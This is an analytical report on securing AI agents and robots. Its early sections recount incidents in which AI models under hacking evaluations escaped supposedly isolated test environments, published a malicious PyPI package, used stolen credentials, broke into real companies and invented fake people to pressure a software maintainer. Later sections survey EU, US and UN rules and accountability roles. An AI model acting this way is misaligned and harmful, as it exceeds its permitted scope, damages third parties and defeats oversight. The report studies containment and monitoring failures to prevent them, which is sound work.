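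- Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing hidden hostile code on PyPI, a public website that programmers use to install software written in Python. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get into that company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.
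- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

Meta was another Irregular customer. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark model broke into a company's systems and, according to The Information, made changes there. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed.

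#### Who had checked the environment

Irregular's staff normally check that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but this time the check missed a little-known website, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Nobody seems to have checked whether the machines were connected to the internet. In its July account, Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew the machines were online. Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers. Neither account names anyone responsible for confirming that the environment was isolated.

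Irregular was the obvious party to test the environment because it had built it. But Anthropic had good reason to demand proof, because it was supplying models without their usual protections against misuse for hacking. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted relying largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. That spring, the company had moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work, but the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

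Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. If Anthropic is right, the open connection affected more than one exercise, and checking one environment would not have been enough.

They also disagree about how much the models were at fault. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original test with clearer signs that the systems were real, it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Irregular does not think its main incident shows anything notable about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly protected.

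Whoever is right about the models, a reviewer could have asked whether anyone had tried to reach the internet from inside the environment that day. The test would take minutes, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is the strongest argument that a review would have worked. However, Irregular deliberately allows internet access in some exercises to make them realistic, so a tester who found a connection might have assumed it was intended unless someone had written down that it was not.

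Closer monitoring might also have limited the damage. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Katie Moussouris, founder of a company that helps others manage software vulnerabilities, said she was surprised that the developers had not watched the tests in real time. Irregular argues that logs from a hacking test normally contain many attacks, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. This explains why people reading the logs might miss an attack, but where the test was supposed to be offline, a simple alarm on connections to outside addresses would have avoided that problem.

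### A risk accepted and not revisited

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a test with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

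In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said several cases came close.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the team relied on general monitoring because nobody had built monitoring for the test itself.

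In this case, AISI had decided to accept the risk of internet access with earlier generations of models. By its own account, it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

A new review in June might well have reached the old conclusion, because AISI says that it did not anticipate behaviour this severe. A warning came on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, and AISI's agents started misbehaving on July 25. An institution that reviewed its accepted risks again whenever a similar organisation reported an incident would have had four days to act, which is enough to pause a test but perhaps not to redesign it.

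### Similarities and differences

Most of the flaws were ordinary ones that a competent reviewer could have looked for without knowing anything about machine learning. Aethon, DJI and the gym's software supplier failed to check whether users had permission for what they were doing, Unitree reused a key, and Irregular and Anthropic did not test a network connection. AISI's case is the exception, because its reviewers would have needed an up-to-date sense of what the models could do.

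Organisations rarely found their own problems. Outsiders discovered all three robot flaws, two of them by accident. Anthropic found its incidents itself, but only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. By then the oldest was about seven months old. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything.

Most of the damage the robot flaws could have caused would have required an attacker, and there is no record of one. The agents found and exploited weaknesses themselves, which should change how a reviewer estimates the chance of an incident. The gym's missing check might have gone unnoticed for years because few members would look for a way to remove each other from a waiting list, but an agent may try it while running an errand. Most of the victims were also strangers to whoever had deployed the agent, which weakens the deployer's incentive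 to pay for a review.

Human attackers also remain a danger. METR (2026), the research organisation that Anthropic has engaged to investigate its incidents, described two attacks on METR's own systems. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May others probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either attack. It called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

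The ROMO and AISI cases show two ways a system can fail after an assessment. DJI's certifiers probably did not test the part that failed, or tested it before it changed. A buyer could have discovered this by reading what the certificates covered. AISI had considered the risk that caused its incident, but only for weaker models. To avoid the incident, it needed a date or an event that would prompt it to revisit its decision.

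## What laws, standards and official guidance require

A law binds everyone in its scope. A technical standard is voluntary until a law or contract makes it compulsory, and official guidance is only advice, even when it comes from a government agency. Voluntary documents also use the word "shall", but only to mark what an organisation must do before it can claim to follow the document.

Three overlapping EU laws deal with the security of AI systems and robots. Most of their security requirements start between January 2027 and August 2028. Medical devices in the US and cars in Europe already need some form of security analysis before anyone can sell them.

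### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network. Medical devices and cars have their own rules. The main duties fall on the manufacturer, wherever it is based. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, points out that anyone who assembles bought-in components into a new product and sells it under their own name is the manufacturer of the whole product. Many robot integrators will therefore count as manufacturers.

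Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks and use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. The assessment must consider at least the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, the environment it will work in, what needs protecting and how long people will use the product. Manufacturers must include the assessment in the technical documentation, which the authorities can demand to see. They must also update the assessment as needed while they support the product, which is usually for at least five years.

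The duty does not mention a threat model by name, but it would be hard to write such an assessment without working out who might attack the product and how. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the European Commission's draft guidance on the Act appeared to extend the assessment to foreseeable misuse and threat scenarios. The Commission published the final guidance on July 27, 2026. Its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirms that the guidance is non-binding, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the authorities who police the market are expected to refer to it. A manufacturer could in principle satisfy the Act without a threat model, but it would probably have to explain to a sceptical official how it had found the risks.

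The Act also treats a remote server as part of the product if the manufacturer designed the server's software, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The Act's example is a manufacturer's cloud service that lets people control smart-home devices from a distance. The servers for DJI's robot vacuum cleaner, where the flaw was, seem to fit this description, so DJI would have to assess them. A cloud service that another company designed independently does not count. If a robot maker rents a language model from such a company, the model's servers will probably be outside the assessment, but the maker must still take care that third-party components do not compromise the product.

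#### Self-assessment

For most products, the manufacturer can assess the product itself and declare that it complies. Stricter procedures, some of which involve an outside body, apply to products that the Act classes as important or critical, such as smart door locks and baby monitors. An ordinary cleaning robot would probably not fall into either class. The Act therefore requires a risk assessment for nearly every connected product, but for most it does not require a security review by people who did not build the product.

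It does not require a named person to accept the remaining risk, either. The manufacturer must provide a single point of contact where users can report vulnerabilities, but the person who answers those reports need not have any authority over the design.

#### Reporting duties and penalties

The duty to report problems began on September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, and it covers products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first warning of a severe security incident is also due within 24 hours.

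The three robot flaws described earlier probably would not have triggered the vulnerability rule, because it requires reliable evidence that a malicious attacker used the flaw, and no such attack is on record. The companies would still have had to fix the flaws under the Act's other requirements, but those do not apply until December 11, 2027.

Products sold before that date have to meet the other requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. For a software update, the test in the guidance is whether it introduces new threat vectors or enables new attack scenarios, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Connecting an existing robot to a language model that can move it would very likely count as a substantial modification, since it makes prompt injection possible.

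A manufacturer that breaks the main rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also have a product withdrawn or recalled. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Each country decides to what extent it fines its own public bodies.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets security requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. Others are products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices or lifts, or help keep such products safe.

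Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and test the system before it goes into use. The provider also has to judge the residual risk acceptable. An approving official makes a similar decision, but the provider decides for all its customers at once, so it may reasonably accept a risk that would be intolerable in a particular hospital.

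Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have a level of cybersecurity appropriate to their purpose and to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, protections must address corrupted training data, tampering with ready-made components used in training, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection is plainly an attempt to change a system's outputs or use, though this list does not name it.

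Most providers whose systems are high-risk because of their use may check their own compliance. The main exception is biometrics, where an outside body must be involved unless the provider follows recognised standards. For high-risk AI within a product, whether an outside body must check it depends on the rules for that product. Breaking the rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

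A product may be subject to both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. If it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration shows that it reaches the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act, it counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity rules. The manufacturer can then use the same evidence for both laws, but Article 9 of the AI Act still applies because it covers much more than security.

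#### The new dates

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most systems, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. Systems that are high-risk because of their use now have until December 2, 2027, and those covered by product rules have until August 2, 2028. The stated reason is that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers separated these changes from a larger package to pass them before the old deadline.

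The postponement lasts longer for systems already on the market, which do not have to comply until their design changes significantly. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system on December 1, 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements. This gives providers an incentive to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone, which is bad for security. An ordinary security patch, however, would presumably not count as a significant change.

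The teaching robots in Tallinn show how uneven the coverage is. The marking robot is probably high-risk, because the Act lists AI intended to evaluate learning outcomes. The attendance robot probably is not, because it uses face data only to confirm that a student is the person on the ID card, and the Act excludes such verification from its high-risk biometric uses. The question-answering robot also seems to fall outside the high-risk category, because it makes no decisions about students, but its language model makes it the most exposed of the three to prompt injection. The Act's categories are based on the harm a system's decisions could do, which is a poor measure of how easily someone could attack it.

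#### The research exemption and the 2026 test breaches

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and tampering, and evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

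It is disputed whether these requirements cover models that escape from a test. The Next Web wrote in October 2026 that the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

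Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. On its face, this exclusion covers at least some of the incidents, such as the one involving Anthropic's unreleased research model. It applies less clearly where the developer tested a model it was already selling.

The exemption in the same article does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The tests did reach the real world, but Anthropic and Irregular thought they were running a simulation, and it would be odd to classify an exercise as a real-world test because someone forgot to disconnect it. However, the Act requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial tests, and it would also be odd if it had no rules for cases where those tests harmed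 a third party.

The exemption looks strongest for models that were still unreleased and weakest for models already on sale. If the lawyers are right that it covers all of these models, the AI Act would not require anyone to check that a test environment is isolated, although laws against breaking into computers would still apply.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

Most robots also count as machines in law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from January 20, 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Some documents still give the original date, January 14, but IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, lists the official correction that changed it.

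Annex III of the Regulation contains a requirement called "protection against corruption". Its main demands are:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a dangerous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the machine's safety depends on, and protect them against accidental and deliberate corruption.
- The machine must collect evidence when someone changes that software or its configuration, whether or not they had permission.

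The Regulation also requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by third parties to cause a hazard. It does not prescribe threat modelling, but manufacturers need to think about attackers to know which attempts are foreseeable. This is a considerable change from the older practice, described by Zhu and colleagues, of setting strict safety rules that ignored intruders.

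The requirement still covers security only where it affects health and safety. If the Regulation applied to the attendance robot in Tallinn, the robot would have to record changes to the software that stops it hitting people, but probably not to the software that matches faces.

Manufacturers have to work out how to meet the requirement, preferably with the help of a standard. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* recommends EN 50742, on corruption of machinery, and IEC 62443-4-2, on industrial components. But Nemko, a certification company, describes EN 50742 as still under development. Without a finished standard, a manufacturer has to make its own case that the machine is adequately protected, and authorities in different countries may disagree on what is adequate.

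Outside bodies must assess some listed kinds of machinery, including machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning and can change their own behaviour. Manufacturers can assess most other machines themselves. Each country sets its own penalties.

The Digital Omnibus also removed machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk regime so that manufacturers would not have to follow two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. For the first year and a half, a robot with a high-risk AI safety function will therefore be subject to the Machinery Regulation's rules on corruption but not to the AI-specific rules in Article 15 of the AI Act. The corruption rules clearly cover an attack that alters the robot's software. It is less clear that they cover a sticker on the floor that makes an unaltered vision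 system misjudge a distance, unless the authorities treat this as a malicious attempt that the control system should withstand.

### Medical devices and cars

In December 2022 the US Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to companies that ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell a medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The company has to:

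- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and provide updates
- supply a list of the device's software components.

The section took effect in March 2023, and in October of that year the FDA began refusing to accept incomplete applications.

The FDA's guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, recommends that companies submit a threat model covering the whole system around the device, including the hospital network and the update process. The law does not mention threat models and the guidance is non-binding, so a company may use another method. But the FDA also decides whether the device is secure enough to sell, and few companies would want to delay a launch by arguing for an alternative.

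The guidance also advises manufacturers to assume that hospital networks are hostile, and that an attacker can alter, drop and replay the messages on them. A server designed on that assumption would not have accepted whatever the browser sent, as Aethon's did. Section 524B can require a security file for an infusion pump before it goes on the market, but it probably would not have applied to Aethon's robot, because a cart that delivers medicines does not diagnose or treat anyone and is unlikely to count as a medical device.

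For cars, the equivalent is UN Regulation 155, which many countries in Europe and Asia apply but the US does not. A manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it has a cybersecurity management system covering development, production and the years after the sale. The authority's certificate lasts up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then identify the critical parts, carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect against the risks it finds, and test whether the protections work.

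An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider, such as attacks on their servers, forged messages to the vehicle and tampering with software updates. The list keeps manufacturers from overlooking well-known attacks, but some may consider only the threats on it, so the regulation also requires them to consider any other relevant risk. The authority, or a technical service working for it, examines the documents and tests a vehicle. Nobody can register the car for sale without the authority's approval. The EU applied the rule to new types of vehicle in July 2022 and to all new vehicles in July 2024.

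Manufacturers can choose how to do the risk assessment. Many use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021 that defines a method called threat analysis and risk assessment. The team lists what is worth protecting, works out how it could be harmed, and rates the damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy. It then traces the paths an attacker could take, rates how feasible each one is, combines damage and feasibility into a risk value, and decides how to respond.

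| Law | Who must comply | Security analysis | Outside check before sale | Applies from | If they do not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products | Documented risk assessment | Only for some important or critical products | Reporting: September 2026; the rest: December 2027 | Fines up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover; recall |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Risk management, with protection against listed attacks | For some biometric systems and regulated products | December 2027 or August 2028 | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
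| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers of machines | Risk assessment, covering attacks that affect safety | Only for listed machinery | January 2027 | Each country sets penalties |
| Section 524B (US) | Applicants for connected medical devices | Evidence of security; guidance recommends a threat model | FDA examines the application | March 2023 | FDA can refuse the device |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturers | Risk assessment that includes listed threats | Approval authority examines and tests | In the EU: July 2022 for new types, July 2024 for all new vehicles | No approval to sell |

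Only the two sector rules require someone outside the manufacturer to review the analysis before products in their scope go on sale. Regulators can manage this because there are relatively few new models of cars and medical devices, and both industries were already used to seeking approval. The Cyber Resilience Act covers far too many products for regulators to review each one before sale. It relies mainly on manufacturers' concern that officials may ask for the documents later, so its effect will depend on how often officials ask.

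### Standards for robots and industrial equipment

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and part 2 is for integrators, who build the robots into working installations. Part 1 covers cybersecurity only where it affects safety. The standard is voluntary, but factory owners often write it into contracts, which makes it binding on the integrators who sign them.

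IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, assigns responsibilities more clearly than most laws do. It has different parts for the company that makes a component, the company that installs it and the organisation that runs the plant. Part 4-1 requires developers to have a threat model for each product and review it at least once a year. Part 3-2 requires dividing an installation into zones of equipment with similar security needs, identifying the connections between zones, assessing the risk to each zone and connection, and setting a target level of protection from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

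Part 3-2 also requires the managers accountable for the plant's safety and reliability to review and approve the results. This is very close to an approving official accepting the residual risk, and none of the product laws above requires it of a robot's buyer. But the series was written for plants, and a university with one wheeled robot would find zones and security levels cumbersome. The standard also gives little help with attacks such as prompt injection, where the harmful instruction arrives through a connection that is supposed to be open.

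### Guidance on securing AI

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. One of its 13 principles is that developers and system operators (the organisations that deploy an AI system) "shall" analyse threats to their systems and manage the risks, taking account of attacks specific to AI. The Code also recommends that they "should" use independent security testers, but an organisation can follow the Code without them.

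ETSI, a European standards body, turned the Code into a technical specification (TS 104 223) in 2025 and then into a European standard (EN 304 223). This makes the Code easier to cite in a contract, but it is still not law. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the government, applies the Code to cases such as a hospital's appointments chatbot and a council's planning assistant. Under the guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously, for a high-risk system, to once a year, for a low-risk one. The guide deliberately leaves out how to verify compliance, on the grounds that this is a job for standards bodies and certifiers. Until they provide a way to verify it, a supplier's statement that it follows the Code is hard to check.

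*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies, goes further than any of the laws in advising organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It adds that simplifying or dropping a repetitive task might be better than handing it to an agent. When CISA (2026) announced the guidance on May 1, 2026, it also recommended comprehensive threat modelling, continuous monitoring and regular security assessments.

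The guidance "strongly recommends" limiting agents to low-risk tasks but doesn't require it, and it seems unlikely that many organisations will do so. The agencies themselves say that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. The advice is also hard to follow, because an organisation has to do part of a threat model, examining what the agent could reach, before it can know whether a task is low-risk. Booking a gym class seems low-risk, but Andrew's agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while doing it.

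The agencies acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature, and that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. To try to fill part of this gap, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency opened a consultation in October 2025 on an agentic AI addendum to its guidelines on securing AI systems. The addendum is voluntary and written for system owners. It advises them to map an agent's workflow and look for weak points in it, so it is more useful than most of these documents to an organisation that has bought an agent and wants to know where to start.

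Advice like this can still have some legal effect. After an incident, a court or an insurer may ask whether the organisation took reasonable care, and having ignored a public recommendation from six national agencies could count against it.

### The gap for users and in-house builders

Most binding duties fall on companies that sell products. The Cyber Resilience Act applies only to products supplied commercially, and excludes software that a public body develops or modifies only for its own use. New York, California and Illinois have passed laws that apply to developers of the most advanced AI models. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent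 audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A business that builds an agent on such a model has no duties under these three laws unless it is itself a frontier developer.

Organisations that use AI or robotic systems can also have legal duties. Under the AI Act, an organisation that develops a high-risk system and puts it into service for its own use counts as a provider and has a provider's full duties. The Machinery Regulation likewise treats someone who builds a machine for their own use as its manufacturer. Deployers of high-risk AI have some lighter duties under the AI Act, and data protection law requires any organisation that handles personal data to keep it secure.

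NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, places the broadest duty on users. It requires organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage the risks to their networks and systems, including risks from suppliers. Their senior management must approve and oversee the security measures, and national laws can hold managers liable if they fail to do so. A hospital with Aethon's robots would normally be covered, but it could comply without reviewing each robot separately because the directive concerns the organisation's security as a whole. Changes to NIS2 were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case.

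Even NIS2 may not cover universities, because each country can choose whether to apply it to educational institutions. For Tallinn's question-answering robot, the robot's maker will have duties for robots it sells from December 2027, and the language model's developer has duties under the AI Act. The university wrote the application that connects the robot to the language model, and it runs the combined system on its own network. If the robot is not high-risk and Estonia does not apply NIS2 to the university, probably no product or cybersecurity law requires anyone to review the combined system. The university could require a review itself, because the Cyber Resilience Act confirms that any organisation may set stricter security requirements for the products it buys or uses.

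## Who is responsible for what

The provider of a robot or AI system knows how it works inside, the integrator knows what else is connected to it, and the deployer knows what it will be used for and who can get near it. A security assessment needs all of this knowledge, so part of the work has to pass from one organisation to the next and can get lost.

### How a duty moves down the supply chain

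Universal Robots, a Danish company, makes robot arms that work alongside people. The *General Cybersecurity* page of its manual warns that connecting an arm to a network can introduce security risks, and assigns the risk assessment to "the integrator or competent, qualified personnel". They have to identify the threats, divide the installation into zones of trust with defined connections between them, and specify what each component needs.

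Handing this over makes sense because Universal Robots cannot know whether a customer will put the arm on an isolated network or on one shared with office printers. But the instruction names two possible parties and doesn't make anyone responsible for checking that either did the work. Suppose an integrator installs an arm with no network connection and reasonably decides that there is little to assess. A year later, a maintenance engineer plugs in a cable so that a supplier can monitor the arm remotely. That connection creates the risk described in the manual, but the integrator left long ago and the engineer may never have opened the manual.

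Zhu and colleagues describe a real robot in which someone neglected a much smaller duty, changing a default password. The MiR-100 is a wheeled robot that moves goods around factories. Its safety controller cuts power to the motors when laser scanners detect something too close. Whoever built the controller into the robot left its default password unchanged, and the robot's Wi-Fi also had a default password. An attacker could connect by Wi-Fi, download the safety program, make it ignore the scanners and load it back. The robot would still detect people in its way but would no longer stop for them. The attacker could also disable the emergency stop. The manufacturer has since fixed the problem. The controller's maker presumably expected the installer to change the password.

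A deployer has the most power to define responsibility for security assessments before it pays for the system. The purchase contract can specify who will assess the installation, which later changes require a new assessment, and who receives the results. Connecting the system to a network should be one of those changes. The manufacturer's assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act will not replace an assessment of the installation, because it cannot cover the details of a particular factory's network.

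### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. According to the official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months
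- suspend the system, and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first.

Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Public bodies may not use a system if they find that it should be in the EU's database but isn't.

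A deployer can meet these duties without a threat model, an independent security review or an approving official. It needs someone to oversee the system, but that person may know nothing about security, like the lecturers in Tallinn who watched their robots for wrong answers. Article 27, reproduced as amended in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires many public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. This assessment covers attackers only indirectly.

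Deployers may also struggle to prove that they have met even these duties. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisation chart as evidence of oversight. Its *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends recording who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

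### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can unintentionally take on the provider's much heavier duties, including those on risk management and cybersecurity. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if the deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, a contract may allocate the duties differently.

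A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original compliance assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The HR department reconfigures it to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The retailer has then very probably become the provider.

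The outcome is less clear if HR only changes the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings, or retrains the system on the past year's applications. Schnurr says this depends on which changes the original assessment anticipated, and that providers can choose how broadly to write that assessment. A deployer should therefore ask for a list of the permitted changes before making any. Schnurr's paper had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition of "substantial", but the ambiguity in the examples seems real. The Commission was still preparing guidelines when the paper appeared in June 2026.

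Organisations that build on a language model are most likely to become providers by changing its purpose. A company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to build a tool that ranks CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the model. Schnurr is less sure that a university becomes one when its lecturers use the chatbot to write exam questions and sample answers but mark the exams by hand.

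When a deployer takes over as provider, the original provider has to help. Since July 2026 the law has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A model supplier can put this in its terms, and a customer who ignores them could then have all of a provider's duties without the supplier's documentation. The Act separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, but a supplier that forbids the use is unlikely to sign one. The customer should therefore read the supplier's terms before the project begins.

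### Dividing the work inside the deployer

The AI Act mostly lets deployers decide which of their people do what. The NCSC advises that, before connecting an AI agent to real systems or data, organisations decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The advice, republished by New Business, adds that these people need the power and an incentive to intervene.

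Those questions can also cover a system's whole life, and robots as well as agents. The division of responsibilities below is one workable option. The *operator* is the person who runs or supervises the system day to day, and the *supplier* is the outside provider or integrator.

| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration in the organisation's list of systems | Implementer | System owner | Supplier | Security reviewer, approving official |
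| Threat model | Implementer | System owner | Security reviewer, operator, supplier | Approving official |
| Security testing | Security reviewer | Security reviewer | Implementer, supplier | System owner, approving official |
| Approval | Approving official | Approving official | System owner, security reviewer | Implementer, operator, supplier |
| Patching | Implementer, with updates from the supplier | System owner | Security reviewer | Operator |
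| Monitoring | Operator | System owner | Security reviewer, supplier | Approving official |
| Emergency stop | Operator on duty | System owner | Nobody | Everyone else, afterwards |
| Retirement | Implementer | System owner | Security reviewer, supplier | Approving official, operator |

In a small organisation, the operator can also be the system owner or the implementer. The security reviewer should not also be the implementer or the system owner, and the system owner should not also be the approving official. Patching the system and retiring it are the tasks most likely to be neglected, because the implementer has often moved to another project by the time they are due. The system owner then has to find someone else to do them.

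#### One accountable name

Several people may work on a task, but only one should answer for it, because two people can each assume that the other has done it. This should be a named person rather than a committee, with a deputy for absences, so that there is someone to phone at night.

There is some evidence that organisations without a clear owner for AI security protect their AI systems less. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals. Respondents whose organisations had not yet decided who was accountable for AI security were about twice as likely to report having no dedicated protection for any AI asset as those whose chief information security officer (CISO) was accountable. The undecided group was small, though, and organisations that are slow to name an owner are probably slow to buy protections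 too, so naming someone might not change much by itself.

#### An independent reviewer

The system owner usually wants the system to launch and so has a reason to see its risks as small. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports that at 42% of surveyed organisations the head of IT alone decides which AI to buy, and that whoever decides is usually also accountable if it goes wrong. Schellman argues that a risk assessment is harder to trust when the assessor benefits from a low rating. Schellman sells audits and gives no sample size, so the percentage deserves little weight, but the argument does not depend on the figure.

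Schellman still wants one executive to be accountable, with security, legal and other staff contributing their own assessments. The table follows the same principle. It assigns accountability for the security tests to the reviewer, because a reviewer who answers to the system owner could be pressured to soften the results. For the same reason, the reviewer should not report to the person running the project. A university with only one security specialist could exchange reviewers with another university.

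#### An approving official who can refuse

An official's approval is only a formality if they cannot refuse it, and an official without a budget for fixes can only accept the risk or cancel the project. Organizations may also hold someone accountable without giving them authority. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that CISOs could be blamed for AI incidents they had no power to prevent.

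An official whose budget covers incidents has good reason to pay for a review, unlike the implementer. But an official who pays for every failure and gets no credit for useful systems will reject too many of them. The best person to decide is probably a senior manager whose area benefits from the system and would also be harmed by an attack on it.

#### Someone who can stop it

ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) presents answers from more than 3,400 professionals in auditing, security, privacy and related fields. Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. The 56% suggests that many organisations have not told their staff how to halt their AI systems. It does not mean that most organisations are unable to do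 so, since many of the respondents would not be responsible for halting a system themselves.

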